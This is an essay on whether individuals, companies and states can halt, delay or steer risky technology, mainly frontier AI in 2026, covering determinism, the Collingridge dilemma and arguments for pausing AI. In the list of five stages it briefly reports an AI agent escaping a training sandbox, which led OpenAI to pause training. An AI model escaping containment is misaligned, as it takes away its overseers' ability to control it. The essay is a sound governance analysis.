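# Whether individuals and societies can prevent companies from deploying risky technology

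## What it means to prevent a company from deploying a technology

Companies regularly try to sell or use technologies that other people consider dangerous, and scholars of technology have long asked whether those people can prevent it. The question has come up over nuclear power, genetic engineering, medicines and proposals to cool the planet by geoengineering. In 2026 people raise it most insistently about artificial intelligence (AI). Deploying a technology means putting it to use outside the research setting, by selling it, releasing it to the public or running it in the company's own operations.

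The AI case is odd in that several of the people asking for restraint run the companies in question. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar plea eleven weeks earlier, but no new law had followed and the models had kept getting stronger.

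David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought the plan too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he asked for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. Karpf had already objected to letting the industry police itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei also rules out a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Those are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Much of the dispute over AI is about what would be good, and the rest is about what anyone can do.

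### Halting, delaying and steering

Halting a technology means the company never deploys it. Delaying it means the company deploys it later than it otherwise would, and steering it means the company deploys it in a different form. People arguing in public tend to confuse the three, so anyone who shows that a total ban is hopeless seems to have shown that nothing can be done.

Most of the measures Anthropic announced in late 2026 would delay AI development without stopping it. The company postponed pre-training its next model (the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to help build the next one. Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei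 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He calls the general approach pacing, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains as slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up.

Cars are the clearest example of steering. Governments allowed them but required manufacturers to make them cleaner, though only after millions of dirty ones were already in use, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts. A moratorium stops a technology for a limited time or until someone meets a condition. It is harder to classify in advance, because it is a delay if someone meets the condition and a halt if nobody ever does.

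### Five stages

A technology usually passes through five stages, and a company can run into an obstacle at any of them.

1. Research, in which people find out whether the thing can be done at all.
2. Development, in which engineers build a working version. For AI this is mostly training, and it needs compute, the chips and computing capacity on which models learn and run. OpenAI stopped here for a while in September 2026. After an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it), the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", in the company's words as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.
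3. Internal use, in which the company puts the technology to work for itself.
4. Release, by sale or by public access.
5. Spread, in which other people come to hold the technology because they copied it, stole it or built their own. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reach this stage at the moment of release.

Internal use is the kind of deployment that outsiders most easily overlook. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper predicts that the most advanced systems will be used internally first, because a company that can automate some of the work of its AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour, pulls further ahead of its rivals. Internal use may be brief or may last for the model's whole life. OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally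 for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*).

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were using their strongest models internally but had not released them. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed these models were safe to release. An Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, made with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. That would stop release but not internal use, and it would not remove the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models had already caused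 some of the industry's worst safety incidents.

A law can also cover one stage and not the next. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use is still an open question, which Pistillo examines in a chapter of legal commentary. Technology law can avoid such gaps. Stix and colleagues found rules in industries such as pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous biological agents that limit who may handle a substance inside the organisation.

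### Who can act, and with what

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and easy for its owner to collect, while the harms tend to come late and be spread thinly across many people. A company's interests therefore differ from everyone else's, and anyone who wants it to decide differently needs leverage over it. The main kinds of leverage are law, money, labour, reputation and control of an input that the company cannot do without.

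A single person's influence comes mostly from their labour and reputation. An engineer can resign, refuse a task or tell a newspaper about it, and a customer can buy elsewhere. One such act seldom does a large company much harm unless the person is very hard to replace or knows something damaging. Organised groups (unions, campaigners, shareholders, staff who sign the same letter) combine the small influence each member has. Constantin's list of the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal of 30 November includes one from July 2026 signed by 1,134 staff of AI companies.

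Companies can influence each other's safety practices. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other firms became much more interested in the practice, and he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. His account should be discounted somewhat because he is a chief executive describing his own strategy. It also concerns practices that a rival can adopt while still selling its product, so it is evidence that companies can influence how rivals deploy a technology, but hardly any evidence that they can prevent them from deploying it. Financial incentives often favour deployment. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange earlier in November, and The Straits Times took the gap between the 14 days it adopted and the 60 to 90 that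 Amodei recommended as a sign of the pressure investors put on AI companies.

States have the strongest single means of prevention, because they can ban a technology and punish anyone who deploys it anyway. They can also cut off inputs, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips. Amodei wants Congress to consider giving the government power to block training runs or releases, because he thinks only a legal mandate binds every company. But a state's law binds only companies within its reach, and others may continue elsewhere. Coalitions of states exist to close that gap. Lifland argues for a coalition because he thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower development, and the United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China. If it slowed down alone, it would lose its lead before the work was finished. His argument would be much weaker for someone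 who expected the safety work to take one year.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing matters as well as leverage, and the standard account of why comes from Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: somebody must know that the harms exist or are coming, and it must still be possible to change the technology. His trouble was that the two seldom hold together. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of the motor car, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or urban smog. Now everybody knows about the harms, and whole economies run on cars. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets the reasoning out as a formal argument:

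1. Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. At the early stage, control is not possible.
3. At the late stage, control is not feasible.
4. So control is either not possible or not feasible.

A technology is hard to change in the late stage because it has become entrenched. Other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. By the time a regulator knows enough to act, the technology also has owners, workers and customers who will fight to keep it.

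If the argument worked in this strict form, nobody could ever control any technology. But Collingridge wrote only that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves room for exceptions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) likewise reads him as describing an obstacle that good institutions can overcome. The first premise is the weak one because, as Croy objects, knowledge arrives by degrees. Most technologies go through a long period when people can predict some effects and can still change some things. A forecaster in 1990 could say a good deal about the consequences of electric cars because ordinary cars had been around for most of a century.

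The record since 1980 supports the softer reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have done well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, because regulators can anticipate it. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of competent operators build precautions into their equipment and routines. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. All three conditions seem to apply to general-purpose AI.

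Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without the forecasts that Collingridge thought impossible. That seems right as an objection to making every technology correctable regardless of expense, but it has less force when the choice is between two ways of deploying the same technology. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off at any time, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. One can tell which decision is easier to reverse without forecasting the harm, though one would still need some forecast to judge what the difference is worth.

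*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier scholarship, that many risks of generative AI came to light only after companies had deployed it widely. That fits Collingridge's account better than the unreleased models of late 2026 do. People inside the companies saw worrying evidence about those models before release, when holding back was still comparatively easy, but legislators and voters had to rely on what those people chose to disclose.

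### The counterfactual test

Someone prevented a deployment if, without them, the company would have deployed the technology, or done so sooner or in a more harmful form. A product that a company dropped because nobody would pay for it does not count, however hard people campaigned against it. The same condition applies to restraint, which means deciding not to develop or deploy something despite having both the means and an incentive to do so.

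Applying the test takes care because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law or the protest. For example, Mills's sources say that the companies have struggled to make their unreleased models safe enough for the public. But Stix and colleagues had predicted a year and a half earlier that AI companies might cut back on releases to keep their best systems for themselves and gain a competitive advantage. Both motives may contribute, and the fact that a model is unreleased does not show how much each one matters. Anthropic's 14-day wait raises a smaller version of the same problem, since the rule causes no delay if the company would have spent two weeks checking a new model anyway.

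The effect of stopping one company also depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else will do what a person or company declines to do. A six-week delay at Anthropic delays the technology worldwide by six weeks only if no rival fills the gap. Amodei justifies his company with a similar comparison. He argues that the overall risk from AI can be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, but admits in the same essay that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to determine which effect is larger. Considering what would have happened otherwise can also reveal successes that are easy to miss. A firm that never proposes a product because it expects a regulator to refuse it leaves almost no trace, so a list of famous bans probably understates what regulation has prevented.

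The debate over whether societies can control technology is older than AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), most scholars of technology reject this view and study how societies shape what gets built, yet almost every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as in some way out of control. Determinists expect a profitable technology to be deployed regardless of what people want, because some company or country will always go ahead. Their opponents hold that societies have refused profitable technologies before and can do so again. Others think that people have partial influence, more at some stages than at others, and should plan around how much they have.

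## The view that technology cannot be stopped

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, began studying technological determinism as a doctoral student. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled his department telling him that nobody serious held the view.

Some people outside universities hold this view openly. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect humanity to develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone now decides. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job.

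Determinism combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about how society adapts to it. The economist Heilbroner (1967) treated the two separately in *Do Machines Make History?*, and the second can be true even if the first is false. For example, a steam-powered mill needed workers to come to the factory and keep its hours, regardless of who had decided to build it. Only the first claim directly concerns whether anyone could have stopped the mill. Defenders of the first claim base their arguments on the order of invention, competition, the growth of technical systems and the spread of knowledge.

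### The order of invention

Heilbroner believed that technology advances along a single avenue. No society could reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. Barnett and colleagues add that each step tends to come soon after it becomes possible. Together the two texts give this argument:

1. A technology needs knowledge and industrial skill that only earlier technologies can supply.
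2. Technologies therefore arrive in a more or less fixed order.
3. Once the requirements for the next one exist, many people are able to invent it, and somebody soon does.
4. So preventing any one of them from inventing it hardly changes what gets invented.

The first premise is the most secure. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton wanted one that did useful work, but they struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder because that required an industry that could cast large iron parts accurately. Heilbroner also noted that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, and he thought many scientists could predict the general state of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead.

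The third premise is based on cases of simultaneous discovery. Sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas were already collecting such cases in 1922, and Barnett and colleagues describe several. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

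These cases are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable, but weaker evidence that people promptly invent whatever they can, because a list of simultaneous discoveries cannot include an invention that nobody made. Dafoe himself mentions the seatbelt, which people could in principle have invented before the car, yet drivers waited decades for it.

A technology can also be invented without being widely deployed. French and then English makers introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country because governments showed little interest and the market offered little incentive. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild tradition. Heilbroner wrote that the general level of technology may follow its own path, but he accepted that the areas in which people apply it reflect social influences.

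### Competition between societies

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe proposed that technologies spread even where people do not want them because military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. This was his reply to opponents of determinism, who often say that technology merely gives people an option they can decline.

1. A technology gives the groups that adopt it a military or economic advantage.
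2. At least one group adopts it.
3. That group can then take resources from the others, or threaten to.
4. The others must adopt the technology too, or lose the means to go on living as they chose.
5. Over a long enough time, the technology spreads however many groups would rather do without it.

His main case is Japan, which under the Tokugawa shoguns turned away from firearms and most contact with the outside world for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years a revolution had brought in a government determined to modernise. Economic pressure can lead to the same result more gently. Britain long kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its taste for local government, until the cost became excessive and it built a national grid.

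Dafoe thinks the mechanism holds only in some circumstances. The sea protected Japan, and a country on the Asian steppe could not have held out nearly as long. He also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still have a strong influence on domestic politics. The scale of analysis also matters, since researchers who study particular decisions usually conclude that people shaped the technology, while those who study centuries usually find a pattern that nobody chose. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon. In his analogy, people who explain waves by wind and thrown stones should not dismiss the observation just because nobody has yet explained how the moon could pull on water.

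Wars are rare, so most of this pressure comes from what people expect their rivals to do, and those expectations can be wrong. Technology and Society describes how Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt about uranium research and German interest in it, led to the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, so fear of competition seems able to drive development even when there is little actual competition.

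### Systems that nobody steers

An older group of writers thought people had lost control of technology even without pressure from rivals. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the pursuit of whatever works best. He thought people still make choices, but under pressure, and that *la technique* determines what they choose. Lewis Mumford described people as cogs in what he called "the Machine". *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) examined out-of-control technology as a theme in political thought.

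They argue, roughly, that a large technical system works only if people behave as it requires. On this view, each engineer or official who goes along makes a sensible choice given the system as it stands, but together their choices extend it in a direction that none of them picked. Langdon Winner added that people who keep adding one invention to another risk drifting on a "sea of unintended consequences", guided by neither a plan nor a fixed law of history.

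Later scholars, the social constructivists, objected that "technology" in this sense is an abstraction. When they studied particular inventions, they found people with interests and ideas making decisions. Early bicycle makers had several competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and nothing guaranteed that the winning design would prevail. This is a fair objection to treating technology as an agent, but a weaker one to the claim that thousands of separate decisions can add up to something no single participant could have changed.

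Dafoe separates several claims that people call determinism. These claims have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to stop a company.

| Type | Claim | Consequence for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | People build their political aims into technology, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots | Whoever controls the design has influence, and others can contest it |
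| Technological momentum | A system that people have already built has inertia, as in cities laid out for cars | Late prevention is costly, but early prevention need not be |
| Unintended consequences | Inventions have effects that nobody foresaw | People may be able to stop a company but not know that they should |
| Competitive selection | Rivals' pressure forces reluctant groups to adopt | Refusal lasts only as long as rivals cannot or do not end it |

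The argument from competitive selection is the only one that comes close to implying that prevention must fail, and even it implies this only for the long run. Momentum is much the same as the entrenchment that Collingridge worried about.

### Knowledge that has spread

Once a technology's methods are public, a government that wants to suppress it has to keep them from everyone, because one surviving copy is enough to preserve it. If copying is easy, the argument goes, suppression will fail somewhere, and the technology will spread again from there. Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated by carrying the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government back door. Those efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread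 over the internet.

Japan's firearms are a difficult case for this argument, although they come from the determinists' best example. According to Dafoe, the shogunate brought the gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. That worked because gunmaking was a craft practised by a limited number of people, in a country with little foreign contact. The same approach would not work for a file that anyone can download.

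Most technologies spread more easily than a craft but less easily than a computer file. Someone may know exactly how to make a thing and still lack the factories, materials or money, as Heilbroner's account of the steam engine shows. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They take this as evidence that inventions come quickly once they are possible, but it is equally evidence that the timing depended on hardware as well as knowledge. The argument that a technology cannot be stopped because it spreads is therefore very strong for open-weight models already in circulation, and weaker for the next frontier model, which somebody still has to train on a great many chips.

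### Inevitability in the AI debate

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and Barnett and colleagues give one of the plainest statements of their case for inevitability. They argue that any nation that declines AI will fall far behind, so full automation will come, and that people should be glad of it. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but deny that anyone can permanently give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the timing can still change.

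The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a less straightforward case. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) with texts from two other camps. They found that Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity, and progress under them as more or less assured. Yet he also treats regulation as an enemy, which he would have little reason to do if it could not slow technology down. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene. This stretches the term too far, because a warning that disaster will follow unless people act assumes that they can act.

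Company leaders use similar language. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) concludes that 2024 essays by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and by Amodei both present artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) as historically inevitable. The evidence is stronger for Altman, who describes the "Intelligence Age" as the next in a series that began with the Stone Age, though he also says that "human will" paves the path to it. The passage Barkett quotes from Amodei is about the spread of democracy, and it is hedged: "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by AI executives from 2017 to 2025. Claims of inevitable progress were part of the dominant optimistic narrative, but the executives varied widely in how closely they followed that narrative.

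Some people who don't profit from this assumption also hold it. In an October 2025 video, the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders took for granted that AI would transform the world, and proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Technology and Society counts this as determinism because such a policy adapts society to AI rather than changing the technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technological change works. That would help explain why people who have seen the same models disagree so completely about what anyone can do.

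### "Someone will build it" and "this company cannot be stopped"

Even if the determinists are right that somebody will build a given technology, people may still be able to stop a particular company from building it. If the police had jailed Hall in 1886, they would have stopped him, but Héroult would still have had his process. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that Mechanize can choose between hastening automation and waiting for others to start it. How much waiting would achieve depends on how replaceable Mechanize is.

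Their handling of exceptions supports the same conclusion. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar price, and they consider human cloning weak evidence because its advantages would take decades or centuries to arrive. For them, the real test is a technology with no substitute. Advanced AI as a whole may well have none, but one company's model usually does, because customers can switch to a rival's. By the same reasoning, a government should find it fairly easy to restrain a single company.

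The main reply to determinism is that it describes long periods and large populations, and doesn't settle when a technology arrives, what form it takes or who introduces it. Differences in timing can be enormous. Japan's refusal, used as an example of competition winning in the end, lasted about two centuries. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had independently developed irrigation, currency and standing armies. But the Spanish had steel and guns first, and they conquered the Aztec empire within a few years of landing.

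For AI the gaps are probably years rather than centuries. Dafoe notes that key ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, and that once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can discover the next one by chance. But many proposals for slowing AI are for delays of only months or years, which would be too short to show up in the patterns that determinists study.

Barnett and colleagues would dispute that the form a technology takes is open to choice. They argue that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that help them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is plausible as a long-run forecast, but it leaves largely open what safeguards the robots have and who is responsible for the damage they do. In *Technocalvinism*,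 Drago (2025) replied to Mechanize that people can steer development by advancing some technologies ahead of others. Dafoe thinks this idea is important but hard to carry out, because someone has to identify two workable paths and predict where each leads.

The argument from competition still applies in a narrower form. When a technology brings a large and quick advantage, has no good substitute and is cheap to copy, a permanent ban has to hold against every capable rival, and showing that one company can be stopped does not make that easier. Dafoe advises putting effort where its effects will last, rather than where the system will fully offset them.

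Rivals' ability to agree to hold back can also change. Kulveit objected to the Mechanize essay that humanity is poorly coordinated now but may not remain so. Heilbroner had said something similar in 1967. He considered determinism a problem of one historical period, in which people had unleashed technical change while the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". He expected it to last until the public gained far more control over technology.

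## The view that societies can refuse a technology

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, argued that people refuse profitable technologies all the time, though determinists treat such refusals as extraordinary. She was writing for people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity but had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She had no firm view on which slowdowns, if any, would be wise, though she tentatively guessed that some would be. Her main claim was that nobody had good grounds for ruling the idea out.

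She uses "slowing down" to mean reducing the general pace of AI progress, moving effort from riskier kinds of AI to other work, or halting some kinds of work until people are confident that they are safe. A halt would be permanent for any system that turned out to be inherently unsafe.

### Declining to build is ordinary

People could make countless things that nobody makes, because they would be worthless. Grace puts sufficiently dangerous AI in this group. If a machine would probably destroy the world when given a task, its builder would gain nothing from it, so people would build it only by mistake. She accepts that builders may well make that mistake, or may expect to be rewarded before the harm arrives. So she lists technologies with economic value that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a great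 deal of medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Human cloning and genetic engineering are the most important cases in the dispute with determinists. Grace thinks both would make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued them, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. Dafoe's mechanism predicts adoption under these conditions, although Barnett and colleagues can answer that the advantage would take too long to arrive.

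She also doubts that economic pressure is very strong even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Most people who want to slow AI would be delighted with an eleven-year delay.

Cases like the strep vaccine also worry readers who otherwise sympathise with her. One of them, who had seen an early draft and ranked the finished essay among the most important posts of 2022, wrote that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, and that this creates a huge presumption against stopping almost any technology. The reader also noted that the popular arguments against AI (lost jobs, copyright, disinformation) would count against many other inventions.

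Grace replies that rejecting one technology because it would probably destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and wants a temporary US-Chinese pause, made a similar point to Semafor in July 2026, saying "We're not exactly de-growthers". This is a good answer if AI really is unusually dangerous, but it doesn't help someone who merely dislikes AI. It is also hard to reconcile with Grace's claim that regulators need not understand AI to slow it down, because ignorant rules obstruct things too. They do, but they also obstruct harmless things, so anyone who takes the presumption seriously has a reason to want narrow rules.

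### Whether developers are in an arms race

Many people think AI developers are in an arms race, in which each has to build because the others will. Grace tests this with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In the first version, the arms race, a player who builds alone takes all ten units the other owns. In the second, both players lose everything if either builds. In the third, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the result is the same as in the arms race. The first player's average payoffs are as follows.

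| | Arms race | Building always destroys everything | Building destroys everything half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the second player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In the second game, building always destroys everything, so it is never the better choice. In the third, each player does best to copy the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building.

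Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. With her payoffs, the game is an arms race while the chance of destruction is below 45%, and nobody should build once it is above 90%. If destruction meant a more realistic loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.9%. The upper one would stay at 90%, because a player whose rival is building faces the same chance of destruction whether or not that player also builds. A larger loss therefore makes it much easier for two players to hold back together, but does little to make it sensible to hold back alone.

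A more detailed model in the same essay gives a possible reason for one side to hold back even if the other doesn't. Each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. She supposes that unaligned AI (AI whose goals don't match what people want) has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival puts no effort into safety, a side that puts all its effort there has no chance of winning. It should still choose safety, because its work brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the lost chance of an unsafe victory. Because other plausible inputs give the opposite result, the models show only that racing isn't obviously right, as she acknowledges.

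One commenter objected that developers face a series of small decisions about whether to make a model 1% better than the current best, rather than a single decision to build. Each step usually goes well, and nobody knows at what level models become catastrophic. If 99 labs think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can take it. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for any restraint that depends on each company's own judgement. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) offers a partial remedy, which is to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause.

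### Whether a stop binds only the careful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of the essay, worried that slowing AI would mostly penalise the companies that care about safety. For instance, the public might demand limits on compute, which might constrain companies that have safety teams but not firms that say they are only building powerful tools.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, made the international version of this objection in reply to Sharpe. Unless an agreement is strong enough to last, he argued, an American slowdown narrows the country's lead over China. Both countries would then have less slack for safety work, and less ability to pause, just when the most dangerous systems arrive. A commenter called Larks suggested three ways this could turn out to be false:

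- China takes a commanding lead and has more slack than anyone had before.
- China feels less need to hurry and pauses too.
- China slows down because it has been copying American models and smuggling American chips.

Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close and China to slow mostly early on, when it would matter less. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the third, because weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to distil (to train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one) and less to steal. If China refused a deal, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, which would limit the harm Shulman describes but not remove it.

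In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, rejected the idea that companies are trapped in a race. He argued that extinction would kill the builders along with everyone else and that the benefits of AI would spread widely, so he thinks companies race because they estimate the risks and benefits differently. Although Barnett is a determinist, his argument supports Grace's view, because better evidence might then be enough to slow companies down. But he probably overstates how far a company's interests match everyone's. A founder could make a fortune from AI, while everyone else would bear the same risk of death without that fortune.

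### Two standards of ambition

Grace holds most strongly that the people she was answering treated difficulty inconsistently. They had spent about fifteen years working on how to design a safe machine that could take over the world, and the difficulty had only made them keener. But when someone proposed persuading people not to build a dangerous one, they dropped the subject because it seemed too hard. She does not think persuasion is obviously much harder than safe design. If people had treated technical safety this way in 2005, she writes, the field would not exist.

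She thinks part of the trouble is that people picture either terrorism or a treaty signed by the whole world. Most of her own suggestions are less dramatic. Researchers could stop working on the riskiest projects, funders could move their money, and labs could agree in advance on what they would do in particular situations. People can also coordinate without an agreement. For example, many people find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones, but hardly anybody wears them in the street because it would now be strange. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would slow AI a fair amount, but admits that she has little evidence.

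Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail, because everyone likes science and jobs, and that it would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. He may still be right about regulation, but his prediction about researchers now looks wrong. By July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies were themselves asking for a way to slow AI down.

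Shah's objection was more personal. His time is limited, and he thinks it does more good in technical safety work. That may well be true of him, but Grace points out that people who say "we" can't slow AI often mean the AI safety community or the United States, and others may be able to pursue strategies that those groups can't. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

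### Whether a pause stores up progress

Grace thinks a delay of a couple of years could be plenty, though a common objection is that all this effort would achieve no more than that. Safety research would continue, governments would change, and public opinion can move very fast, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic arrived. She suspects that her opponents treat any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all.

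Shah objected that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers could suddenly train far stronger models when it ended. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. A sudden jump could be worse than steady progress because researchers and the public would have less time to get used to each new level of ability.

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, searching for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The closest match was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, but speeds never quite returned to the old trend and then stalled again.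 Commenters on the paper's LessWrong copy discussed the US navy between the world wars as another partial case, though no other great power's navy showed the pattern.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors and students also move to other fields during a ban. If AI companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them.

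This is moderately good evidence that overhang is not the normal result of a pause. The evidence would be stronger if the study had counted how many of those technologies went through an outside pause that later ended completely, because there may have been very few. The first explanation is also only partly reassuring, because it means that a pause intended to be temporary may become permanent.

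### Stopping AI at the chips

In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026) proposes an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the non-profit Evitable. He describes AI as a multi-trillion-dollar investment in extremely sophisticated physical devices, not a force of nature, and thinks governments can control the devices.

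With a team of 26 researchers, he proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run approved models but be practically useless for training new ones, even if someone stole them. Governments would gradually retire most or all of the older chips. People could keep using approved AI, so the proposal is much narrower than the blunt obstruction Grace was willing to accept. It would also shrink the hardware part of any overhang, though algorithms could still improve.

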